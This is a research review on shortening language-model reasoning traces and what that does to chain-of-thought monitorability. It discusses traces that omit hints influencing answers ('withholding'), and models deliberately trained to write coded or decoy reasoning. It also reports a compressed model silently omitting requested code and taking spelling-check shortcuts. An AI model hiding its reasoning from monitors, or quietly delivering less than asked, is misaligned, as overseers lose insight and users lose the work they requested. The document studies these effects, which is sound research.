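This shortened the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by 67% on GSM8K and raised its accuracy by 0.2 points. It also shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 51% on MATH-500 and 46% on GSM8K. Verbose and concise traces occupy clearly separate regions in a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, and Azizi and colleagues conclude that verbosity is a directly controllable dimension of model behavior.

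However, any two kinds of text that differ consistently are likely to occupy separate regions. Formal and casual versions of the same calculation would probably also separate, and a vector between them would change the model's tone. In this experiment, the model wrote the verbose traces, while GPT-4o wrote the concise ones under instructions to use mathematics and little English. The vector between these traces could therefore represent brevity, mathematical notation, GPT-4o's style or some mixture of these.

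The paper's sample pair of traces, both adding three polynomials, also mixes several kinds of shortening. The verbose trace has 603 tokens and the concise one 251. Both combine the same three groups of terms, but the verbose trace adds remarks such as "Hmm" and then repeats every sum as a check. A vector based on such pairs would encourage both terser wording and earlier stopping. Azizi and colleagues found that the steered QwQ-32B switched between approaches less often and stopped sooner, so its shortening was not purely stylistic.

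Azizi and colleagues also aimed to keep the steering weak. They chose γ so that steering should change the model's next-token probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of no more than 0.001. By a standard inequality, a divergence this small can't change any single token's probability by more than about 2 percentage points. They estimated the limit from only a small sample, and the effects of steering earlier tokens can add up. Still, if such small changes can remove half a trace or more, the model was probably often close to moving on already. Making "Wait" slightly less likely at hundreds of positions would then be enough to shorten the trace, without any steps moving into the hidden states.

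### Internal ability can grow without compression training

Pretraining may also improve a model's internal reasoning. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a written trace when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and it is lower when a model predicts text better. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without a trace.

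In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and describes the correlation as strong. One would expect this correlation from how language models learn. Text often omits steps, so a network that can predict "408" directly after "17 × 24 =" has a lower perplexity than one that can't. Pretraining therefore rewards some internal calculation even if nobody penalizes long traces.

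This complicates comparisons between generations of models. A new model that writes less than its predecessor at the same accuracy may need fewer written steps because of better pretraining, and a length penalty may only have stopped it from writing steps it no longer needed. Comparing versions trained from the same base model, with and without the penalty, avoids this problem.

Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace. Such a model could leave out steps on request even if it had not become better at doing them internally. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers for each token, as Nanbeige4.2-3B does. Its short traces could come from that design, better pretraining, training to be brief, or a combination of these.

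## Does what disappears from the text stop influencing the answer?

Hidden states are hard to interpret, so researchers have also looked for unwritten influences by examining only the model's inputs and outputs. They add something to the question that is likely to sway the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. If the mention disappears when the trace gets shorter but the influence remains, the model is still using information that the trace no longer reports.

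### The hint test

In the usual version of the test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B from another option, the hint probably influenced it. Researchers define the model's faithfulness as the share of these switches in which the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

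| | Hint changes the answer | Hint doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | The text shows the influence | The model considered the hint and didn't follow it |
| Trace doesn't mention the hint | The text omits something the network uses | Neither the text nor the answer reflects the hint |

Faithfulness can be misleading on its own because it can rise even as more answers have an unacknowledged influence. Suppose a hint sways 200 of 1,000 answers before training and 300 after, and the traces acknowledge it in 40% of those cases before training and 50% after. The number of swayed answers whose traces don't acknowledge the hint grows from 120 to 150.

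Some switches also happen by chance. If a model changes its answer in 9% of repeated runs, spread evenly over three other options, it will switch to the hinted option in 3% of runs without any influence from the hint. In those runs, a trace that doesn't mention the hint isn't omitting a cause of the answer.

Earlier results gave reasons to expect either outcome from shortening. *Inference Time Compute More Faithful a Research Note* reports that two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, acknowledged such cues more often than comparable models without reasoning training. This suggests less reasoning would mean fewer acknowledgments. However, Anthropic researchers observed that shorter traces tended to be more faithful.

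### A length penalty trained on ordinary mathematics

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained models with a reward that penalizes length only in correct answers:

R = correct × (1 − α σ(z)), where z = (length − mean) / standard deviation.

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the mean and standard deviation come from the correct attempts at the same problem. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the penalty between 0 and α. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71. Training a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with this setting for 100 steps cut its output on MATH-500 from 4,086 to 1,678 tokens, while accuracy fell from 93% to 84%.

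In early 2026, two researchers used the same reward to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems. They then gave the models about 5,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with several kinds of hint. They also tested Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter models. Another language model judged whether each trace used the hint as a reason for its answer.

Acknowledgments of relying on the hint became more frequent in all three models as their reasoning became more compressed. The frequency rose roughly linearly with the reduction in median trace length on MATH-500. This is a little surprising, because the reward had nothing to do with hints and the training problems were ordinary mathematics.

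### Are shorter traces simply more open?

The trained model might only be writing more of the short traces that were already more faithful before training. To test this, the two researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's swayed answers by length and measured the original model's faithfulness in each group. They then calculated what its overall faithfulness would be if its traces had the same mix of lengths as the trained model's.

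Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosures of reliance appear in 50% of the original model's short traces and 30% of its long ones, and that half its traces are short. Its overall disclosure rate is then 40%. If 80% of the trained model's traces are short, the change in length alone would raise the rate to 46%. If the observed rate is 55%, the change in length leaves 9 of the 15 points of increase, or 60%, unexplained.

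In the actual experiment, about 59% of the rise was unexplained for the model with the strongest penalty, so training did more than favor the original model's shorter traces. The two researchers point out that the calculation doesn't establish that length caused the other 41%. The calculation also matches traces by length rather than by question. A question that took the original model 1,000 tokens may now take 500, and it is then compared with questions that took the original model 500. If the hint matters more on harder questions, this could account for some of the unexplained rise.

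The researchers did not find the cause. They computed a direction in the hidden states that separated faithful from unfaithful traces, but steering with it could make the model more faithful but not less. They suspect that the direction captured the act of mentioning a hint. In a version of the model trained without a length penalty, traces with more uses of "wait" were more often faithful than other traces of the same length. The researchers speculate that a model that goes back and forth between the correct option and the hinted one may eventually have to cite the hint to decide.

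They also asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input to their choice, using both a positive and a negated form of the question to offset any tendency to say yes. When its trace had mentioned the hint, the length-penalized model was more likely than the original model to say it had used the hint. This was also true when it was given the original model's trace in place of its own, so differences between the traces can't explain the result. But a model can't recall how it produced a trace that another model wrote, so training may have changed how it interprets such text or answers such questions, not how well it reports on its own computation.

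### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Arora and Zanette, in contrast, had found that faithfulness fell. The summary site Papernotes, in its summary of *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gives a faithfulness score of 0.622 before training, about 0.5 after training with α = 0.1, and 0.301 for a model without reasoning training. These figures may be unreliable, because the site lists the original model's accuracy on MATH-500 as about 86%, while the paper's tables list 93%.

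Much of the disagreement comes from different scoring rules. Arora and Zanette searched traces for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted as faithful. The 2026 experiment counted only traces that gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace in which the model notes the professor's opinion and then decides to work independently is faithful under the first rule but not the second. The invented numbers below, for 100 swayed answers, show how the two scores can move in opposite directions.

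| What the trace contains | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the hint | 40 | 50 |
| A mention, but no stated reliance | 35 | 15 |
| Stated reliance | 25 | 35 |
| Score by mention | 60% | 50% |
| Score by stated reliance | 25% | 35% |

The two researchers applied both rules to Arora and Zanette's models and confirmed that the choice of rule matters. They reproduced the earlier results within the 95% intervals for all but one model when they used a rule based on mention. Under their own rule, faithfulness rose with the length penalty for every kind of hint.

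The rule based on mention is more relevant to what disappears from the text, because a reader who sees the professor's opinion in the trace can suspect its influence even if the model denies it. If the trace never mentions the opinion, the reader has no sign of that influence. The rise in stated reliance could have occurred even if more traces omitted the hint altogether.

Faithfulness also differed considerably between hints at the start, middle and end of the prompt, and the researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the earlier numbers. They mainly used the middle, which is more common in other work and swayed the most answers. Because a model's faithfulness score depends partly on the prompt, scores from experiments with different prompts aren't comparable.

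### Cutting reasoning with a prompt

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, shortened reasoning without training in two ways. One method, NoThinking, inserts a sentence in which the model declares that it has finished thinking. The other tells the model to solve the problem within a certain number of tokens. Their cues for multiple-choice mathematics problems included suggested answers, claims about what most people choose, and worked examples that repeat the same answer letter.

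The score for a cue's influence adjusts for how often a model's answers differ between runs without a cue. If two such runs disagree 20% of the time, and a run with a cue disagrees with a run without one 36% of the time, the score is (0.36 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.20. NoThinking nearly doubled this score for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The cues had more influence without the reasoning, which suggests that the models had been using some of it to resist the cues. However, the score counts any change of answer, so it also rises if a cue confuses the model.

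With a token budget, the thinking section's share of the whole response fell from 0.83 to 0.37 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.78 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B. The models also more often failed to mention a cue that had changed their answer, which Yang and colleagues call withholding. They count a mention in either the thinking section or the visible answer, so moving a mention from one to the other wouldn't produce the increase. But they don't compare responses of equal length, so the increase could reflect shorter responses leaving out more in general.

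This result agrees with Arora and Zanette's, which also depends on what the text mentions. It is also compatible with the 2026 result on stated reliance, although prompting a model to be brief may not have the same effect as training it to be.

### Safety, hallucination and other languages

Compression can also change behavior unrelated to planted hints. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared compressed models with their originals on four tests. HarmBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes with tools, so lower is better. MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages. FaithEval tests whether a model admits that the supplied text can't answer a question. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B.

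| Method | HarmBench tokens | HarmBench | AgentHarm | MMLU-ProX | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 682 | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| L1-Exact | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| L1-Max | 505 | 58.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% | 76.2% |
| "Be concise" prompt | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| Preference training | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |

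L1 uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons, and TokenSkip removes tokens from the reasoning. The researchers' own method, preference training, uses pairs of responses in which the better one is also shorter. HarmBench has 400 prompts, so a drop of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance, but L1's drop of 10 or more points probably isn't.

These accuracy losses don't correspond to response length. L1-Max and TokenSkip produced almost equally long responses on HarmBench, but L1-Max lost 10.8 points and TokenSkip lost 3.5. Asking the model to be concise lengthened its responses on this test, and accuracy still fell by 5.8 points. In another model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, preference training cut responses from 1,378 to 376 tokens while accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.2%.

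The base model matters too. L1-Exact slightly improved Qwen3-8B's score on FaithEval, but it lowered DeepScaleR-1.5B's from 51.0% to 34.6%.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the losses. Training may overwrite parameters that the model's safety depends on, or the trace may become too short for the model to consider whether a request is harmful. In the second case, the deliberation would disappear from the text and stop influencing the answer, unlike a hint that influences the answer without being mentioned. The gap between L1-Max and TokenSkip at equal length fits the first explanation better, though TokenSkip may also have kept more of the deliberation.

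The 2026 length-penalty experiment found milder changes. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, the trained models refused tersely more often and with an explanation less often, but their compliance rate barely changed. In 100 ordinary chat conversations, a language-model judge detected no clear change in hallucination, confusion or tone. However, the same training made Qwen3-4B take shortcuts on some long, repetitive tasks.

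### Omission without concealment

A hint test can show that a trace omits something that influenced the answer. It is weaker evidence about whether compression discards the right things, because the hint is already in the prompt. Under Massoli and colleagues' definition, repeating the prompt is waste, so an ideal compressor would use the professor's opinion without writing it down. The prompt doesn't contain an intermediate result such as "340", so if the trace omits it and the answer still depends on it, the network must have computed it internally. Planted hints don't test for this.

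The tests also cover a narrow range of influences. Researchers plant the influence themselves, so they know what to look for, and fixed answer options make a change in the answer easy to detect. A model working on an open-ended problem may rely on a half-remembered solution or a guess about what the user wants. Nobody knows how often traces mention such influences, or whether shortening affects them the same way. The hint experiments that shortened a model's reasoning used only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

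An omitted hint also doesn't show that a model is hiding something. A model that leaves out pleasantries and repeated checks may leave out a hint for the same reason, although Yang and colleagues describe withholding as a form of "scheming". Arora and Zanette's reward depends only on correctness and length, so it creates no incentive to hide a hint. Evidence of concealment would have to be more specific, such as a model omitting a hint more often when told that someone will read its trace, with the length of the trace held constant.

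## Does learned brevity adjust to the problem?

A model that has learned when to stop reasoning should write more when another step is likely to improve its answer and less otherwise, even on kinds of problems absent from its training data. A model that has only learned to write tersely would shorten everything by a similar proportion, whether or not the omitted text mattered.

### When another step is worth its cost

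Rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991, treats each step of reasoning as an action with a benefit and a cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the value of a computation c to a reasoner with beliefs b as

VOC(c, b) = E[max over a′ of U(a′|b′) − max over a of U(a|b)] − cost(c).

Here U(a|b) is the expected value of giving answer a under beliefs b, b′ is the beliefs after the computation, and E averages over the beliefs the computation might produce. The reasoner keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, then answers.

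Suppose a model scores 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.001 points for each token. A check takes 40 tokens, a penalty of 0.04, and finds and fixes half of all errors. If the model assigns a 90% probability to its first total being correct, checking adds 0.05 to its expected score before the penalty, so it should check. If the check finds no error, the probability rises to about 95%. A second check of the same quality would add only about 0.026, less than the penalty, so the model should stop. If the initial probability were 98%, even the first check would add only 0.01, so the model shouldn't check.

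The rule can undervalue steps that only help later if it scores one small step at a time. Writing "340" barely raises a model's confidence in the answer 408 until the model has also written "68" and added the two, so the rule has to score whole sequences of steps.

De Sabbata and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They measure the usable information in a single trace by how much it raises the log probability of the correct answer, then subtract 0.1 per token to get the trace's score. The model wrote four traces per question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that scored above average. Llama-3.1-8B then averaged 146 tokens, compared with 215 after STaR, an older method that fine-tunes on correct traces whatever their length. Accuracy was about the same (63.5% with the new method and 61.9% with STaR).

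De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to adapt to the problem or only to write less. They counted a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The trained models wrote up to 50% less on easy questions than on hard ones. But the test set mixes science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, and the original models did badly without reasoning mainly on arithmetic and logic. A model could therefore produce much of this gap by recognizing the type of question, without judging how hard the individual problem is.

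### Compressing only what the model has mastered

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for a learned policy. Its reward penalizes length only on problems the model has mastered, meaning that all eight of its current attempts are correct. Attempts up to the median length are not penalized. Beyond the median, the penalty rises linearly to 1 for the longest attempt. If the median is 4,000 tokens and the longest attempt has 8,000, an attempt of 6,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.5.

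MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Xiaomi, was trained to shorten its reasoning using only mathematics problems. It was then tested on other tasks, when its accuracy on AIME had fallen by 3 points.

| Test | Subject | Change in accuracy or score (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | −1.7 | −31.7% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −0.8 | −41.6% |
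| GPQA Diamond | Science | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | +1.1 | −33.4% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | +0.9 | −22.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | +3.7 | −31.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −1.3 | −22.1% |

The brevity clearly carried over. Programming results improved because many answers that used to exceed the token limit now fit within it.

Li, Duo and colleagues argue that compression is a sign of "internalized, mature capability" and that the model learns a computation policy, not cosmetic brevity. They report in their summary that responses became 20–40% shorter with comparable or higher accuracy. On AIME, however, these two results mostly come from different stages of training. During compression, accuracy fell 1.5 points with a 28% cut in length and 2.7 points with a 37.5% cut. Further training for accuracy recovered the loss, but the responses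 grew longer again. MiMo-7B-RL and Qwen3-30B-A3B each ended about a point more accurate than they started and only 3% shorter. Most of the shortening disappeared as the models improved, which is odd if brevity is a sign of mature capability.

### A policy or a habit?

Transfer to other tasks doesn't settle the matter, because a terse habit would transfer too. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offer a way to separate a model's general wordiness from its response to difficulty. They write

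average tokens = average workload × mean overhead × κ.

Workload measures how much work a problem requires, for example by the number of steps in a reference solution. Overhead is the number of tokens per unit of workload. The factor κ is above 1 if overhead rises with workload and below 1 if it falls.

If two problems have workloads of 2 and 10, a model that writes 100 and 500 tokens on them has an overhead of 50 on both, and its κ is 1. A model that writes 200 and 400 tokens has the same average length, but its mean overhead is 70 and its κ is 0.71. Halving both of the second model's traces would halve its overhead and leave κ unchanged. Cutting only its trace for the smaller problem, from 200 tokens to 100, would raise κ to 0.93.

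Kaiser and colleagues compared 14 open models on state tracking, arithmetic, proofs and logic puzzles. The models' rankings by mean overhead were similar across tests, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.79. Correlations for κ, which describes how a model's effort scales with workload, ranged from −0.35 to 0.81. Wordiness therefore seems to carry over from task to task, while the scaling of effort depends more on the task. This makes the habit explanation more plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the study compared different models rather than one model before and after compression.

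Li, Duo and colleagues found some evidence that learned brevity adjusts to the problem. Their model shortened its responses more on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME, and its longest responses, often on problems it couldn't solve, stayed near the token limit. But Kang and colleagues found that responses to easy problems tend to have a larger share of their text after the first answer, so a model that checked less on every problem would also shorten its responses more on easy ones. The responses near the token limit are weak evidence too, because a response that would have run far past the limit can become shorter and still reach it.

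Some of the change was in wording. During compression, Qwen3-30B-A3B adopted a "telegraphic" style, with fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd", and used "but" less often. Both changes largely reversed during later accuracy training, but the shortest responses stayed short. This suggests a lasting change beyond style on the easiest problems, although the minimum length depends on very few responses.

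The way this training fails also suggests that the models discriminate poorly between problems. When Li, Duo and colleagues continued compression for too long, every model eventually collapsed into giving wrong answers with no reasoning. Brevity may have spread from mastered problems to ones the model still needed to reason about. Once all eight attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward, so training has no signal with which to restore the reasoning, as Li, Duo and colleagues also note. They suggest that the model learns to fail on purpose because a short wrong answer earns more reward than a correct answer with a length penalty. This is less likely, since under their formula a correct answer never earns less than 0, which is what a wrong answer earns.

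### Cutting everything by the same amount

Learned brevity is easier to see as a habit when a model is trained with a plain length penalty. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for every token. After 50 steps, its accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6% and its average length from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens.

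Because this reward subtracts a penalty for each token, we can estimate where the benefit of reasoning outweighed the penalty. In the table, the benefit is the original model's accuracy minus that of a version that Xie and colleagues trained to answer directly. The penalty is the original length times 0.005.

| Test | Before | After | Cut in length | Value of reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
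| GSM8K | 53.9%, 78.4 tokens | 35.6%, 29.4 tokens | 63% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 97.3 tokens | 8.1%, 39.5 tokens | 59% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| MultiArith | 97.8%, 41.3 tokens | 83.9%, 17.7 tokens | 57% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SVAMP | 64.3%, 40.1 tokens | 54.3%, 16.6 tokens | 59% | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The model shortened its reasoning by about 60% on all four tests. Under this length penalty, a model that adjusted well to the problem would have kept most of its reasoning on MultiArith, where the benefit far outweighs the penalty, and dropped most of it on GSM-Hard.

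The loss of accuracy on GSM8K doesn't by itself show that the model adjusted poorly, because the average reward, which also counts saved tokens, rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. It did adjust poorly on MultiArith, where accuracy fell by 14 points and the average reward fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75.

This result comes from one small, briefly trained model that Xie and colleagues used as a baseline for their own method. With more training, the model might have learned to shorten its reasoning by different amounts on different tests. Still, the result shows that a nearly uniform cut can produce a shorter average.

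### Shortcuts on long tasks

The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's length penalty also tested whether the model took shortcuts. They gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors the text contained. Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of runs. After training, it was right in 84%, and in half of the wrong runs it had checked paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors.

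The model adopted this method at the start of its trace, so the penalty changed its plan as well as its wording and stopping point. It could still do the task properly, since it went back to checking word by word when prompted to think step by step. With 100 runs per model, the 10-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it comes from a single text.

The shortcut may even have been reasonable under the training reward. A correct attempt of average length receives 0.80, so a 94% chance of success gives an expected reward of 0.75. A correct attempt one standard deviation shorter receives 0.89, so an 84% chance of success gives the same expected reward. Most people who want their spelling checked would give brevity less weight relative to accuracy than this reward does.

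The other task was to move one method of a program's class into a separate function and return the complete code. On two of these programs, the most compressed model often wrote the new function correctly, copied the class up to where the old method had been, and stopped, leaving out later methods that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully.

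The model adjusted quite finely to the problem, skipping the copying and keeping the necessary edits. But the instructions asked for the full code, so the model left out something the user wanted. A language model that read the traces couldn't detect the decision to omit methods.

### Does length follow difficulty?

In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose that an ideal model's reasoning should grow in proportion to the smallest number of basic steps that solve the problem. Nobody can compute that number for most problems, so they test two consequences of this proposal.

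One prediction is that a problem with more steps should get more reasoning. The test used 40 questions with 30 versions each, where version N applies the same operation N times, such as an update to a table of numbers. Ten of the eleven models passed, with correlations between steps and length of at least 0.97. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which tended to write less on language questions as the number of steps grew. But the test is easy to pass, because any model that writes out each update will write more when there are more updates, even if it can't estimate how much reasoning a step needs.

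The other consequence is that two unrelated questions asked together should take about as much reasoning as the same questions asked separately. Zhang and colleagues joined 250 pairs of MATH-500 questions from different subjects. The reasoning length for the joint question differed from the sum of the separate lengths by 32–53% of the average sum, depending on the model. Two models trained to control their reasoning length did no better than the best of the others, at 33% and 34%. Some of this difference must be random, since each length averages only eight samples, but a model that adjusts its reasoning length well to the problem should come closer to the sum.

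In one example they give, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a squaring problem but only 817 on a problem that asked for a sum and then the same kind of squaring. It was less accurate on the simpler problem, at 38% compared with 50% on the two-step one.

Fine-tuning can improve how models allocate effort. Zhang and colleagues trained four models on correct traces chosen so that the length for a combined problem was as close as possible to the sum of the lengths for its parts. These models were 1.2 to 3.1 points more accurate on average than versions trained on randomly chosen correct traces from the same source, so better allocation of effort may improve accuracy as well as efficiency.

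Deciding how long to reason about a problem is harder when several problems share a token budget, because tokens used on one could have helped with another. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with visible point values and a single token budget. The table shows how strongly the number of tokens used on a question correlated with three of its features.

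| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. In 20-question exams, the five models that the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. The link between token use and difficulty weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that the models react to difficulty once they start a problem rather than plan for it. When told to plan, the models spread their tokens more evenly but didn't favor valuable questions.

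These models had no special training in brevity or in sharing a budget, and models follow even simple stated budgets only weakly, so the results describe default behavior. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and decide whether to attempt it, which improved scores under tight shared budgets. Models seem able to learn such a policy, but these models needed training aimed directly at it.

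### Agents that take fewer steps

An agent works in rounds. In each round, it reasons, uses a tool such as a code editor, and reads the result. If compression training makes an agent take fewer rounds, terser wording can't be the whole explanation.

Li, Duo and colleagues tested this with MiMo-V2-Flash, a much larger Xiaomi model, on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. After compression on mathematics, coding and logic tasks without tools, the agent's average fell from 110 rounds to 96, and its success rate fell from 73.4% to 72.3%. When they compressed the agent on coding tasks with tools, rounds fell from 96 to 46, tokens from 105,000 to 34,200, and the success rate from 72.1% to 70.3%. Tokens per round fell by about a third, so most of the saving came from taking fewer rounds. The same agent also wrote 24–44% less on mathematics, programming and science tests without tools,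 at similar accuracy.

This is their best evidence of a change in behavior beyond style, especially since the penalty applied to length and not to the number of rounds. But fewer rounds don't necessarily reflect better judgment. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that deleting parts of an agent's past reasoning can by itself change the course it takes. On 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, they randomly removed reasoning tokens after each round from the history DeepSeek V4 Flash would read next, but kept its actions and their results.

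| Past reasoning deleted | Reduction in total input tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.7 |
| 5% | 53.7% | 68.0 |
| 10% | 60.5% | 67.6 |
| 20% | 44.0% | 67.6 |
| 40% | 51.2% | 67.6 |
| All | 63.6% | 71.8 |

Deleting a tenth of the reasoning saved more than deleting a fifth, and almost as much as deleting all of it. The deleted text can account for only a small part of these savings, so most must come from changes in what the agent did next, which Wang, Luo and colleagues call trajectory amplification. An agent rereads its history in every round, so fewer rounds mean much less reading. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 210,000 tokens over 20 rounds but only 55,000 over 10.

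The exact order of the percentages may be partly chance, because the agent's choices are random and a few very long runs can dominate a total. Surprisingly, removing only 5% of the reasoning halved the input, so the run with nothing removed may have been unusually long. Even so, random deletion involves no training and no judgment about which steps matter. Some of the rounds that compression training saved could also have disappeared because the agent had less of its own reasoning to reread.

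Wang, Luo and colleagues also studied when an agent can do without its earlier reasoning. The agent later showed signs of working something out again or replanning in 67% of cases where a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and in 36% of cases where it had already put its conclusions into code, a file or a tool's output. In one office task, deleting only the latest reasoning lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.76. In another test, clearing the reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code did not change the score. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent ran another command and got the same error.

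## What would a decisive test need?

The experiments so far can each rule out one or two accounts of shortened reasoning, but none distinguishes between all four. For example, comparing unfinished runs at the same token can show that something besides the stopping point has changed, but can't identify it. Patching can show that an unwritten value affects the answer, but the patching experiments did not compare a model before and after it learned to be brief. A decisive test would combine such measurements on one model. The design proposed below has not yet been carried out.

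### One starting model, five conditions

The experiment needs an open reasoning model that has had no training in brevity, and questions whose intermediate results a program can calculate, so that researchers know which results a short trace leaves out. The model should also fail on these questions when it can't write out intermediate steps. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) chose three kinds of puzzle this way in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, including one that involves counting the working days between two dates. Qwen3-4B solved 15–18% of the puzzles without a trace and 92.5–100% with one.

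| Condition | What the researchers do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Train the model with rewards for correct answers only | Measures what extra practice alone teaches |
| Plain length penalty | Add the same penalty for every token | Produces the shortening to be explained |
| Content-based penalty | Penalize each token by its surprisal, as Massoli and colleagues did | Tests whether the kind of penalty changes what the model drops |
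| Truncation | Cut the original model's trace to the trained model's length and force an answer | Imitates stopping sooner |
| Terse rewriting | Shorten the wording of the original model's trace, keep every calculation and force an answer | Imitates a wording cut |

The three models should be trained on the same problems for the same number of steps. The two penalties should also produce similar lengths on each type of question, not only on average.

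### What each account predicts

The table compares a model trained with either penalty to the original.

| Measurement | Wording cut | Earlier stopping | Step selection | Internalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations before the first answer | All remain | All remain | Fewer or different ones, with their results | Some results are missing |
| Checks after the first answer | Remain, in fewer words | Shorter or absent | No prediction | No prediction |
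| Accuracy while both runs are unfinished at the same token | Higher | Equal | Higher | Higher |
| Original model's answers from the short trace | As good as from the long one | As good, unless a lost check would have fixed an error | As good | Worse, if the skill is new |
| Restoring the deleted text | No effect | Corrects some errors | Little effect | Helps the original model more than the trained one |
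| Patching an unwritten result | No new effect | No new effect | No new effect | Changes the answer predictably |

The first two rows require only the text. *Reasoning Shift* made a similar measurement on traces that were shorter because the model received a long input. The first candidate answer came 12.4% sooner, and the text after it shrank by 36.1%. Most of that pattern fits earlier stopping, but the earlier first answer needs another explanation.

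A real model will probably match more than one column, so researchers should sort the deleted passages by type and estimate how much of the shortening each account explains.

### Models with a known explanation

Before applying these measurements to a model trained with a penalty, researchers should check that they work on models whose shortening they already understand. They could build four from the same starting model:

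- For a wording cut, they fine-tune it on its own traces with filler phrases removed and every calculation left in place.
- For earlier stopping, they fine-tune it on traces cut at the first answer.
- For step selection, they use traces that solve the problem by a shorter method and write out all the results.
- For internalization, they use Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion of written steps, on multiplication, where it is known to work.

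An analyst who doesn't know which model is which should be able to identify them from the measurements. Another model trained on a mixture would show whether the analyst can also estimate the proportions.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues built models for a related purpose. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 examples per puzzle to produce three kinds of misleading trace. One model learned to write about an unrelated puzzle before answering, so any reasoning about the actual question had to happen internally. Another wrote its reasoning in a code, and a third justified an answer that the prompt had already given. The researchers then measured how the probability of the model's answer changed when they altered the trace. Their test of whether the content matters replaces the trace with an irrelevant one of the same length and computes

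S = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′),

where p is the answer's probability after the model's own trace and p′ its probability after the irrelevant one. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, S is about 0.91. If they are equal, S is 0.

As expected, S fell in the model trained to reason internally. Paraphrasing the trace revealed the coded reasoning, and removing the trace revealed the justifications. But the internal model had been trained on the same kind of irrelevant text used in the test, which partly explains why that text had little effect on it. The internal and coded models were also hard to train without losing accuracy. A more convincing test would use changes to the trace that were absent from the models' training.

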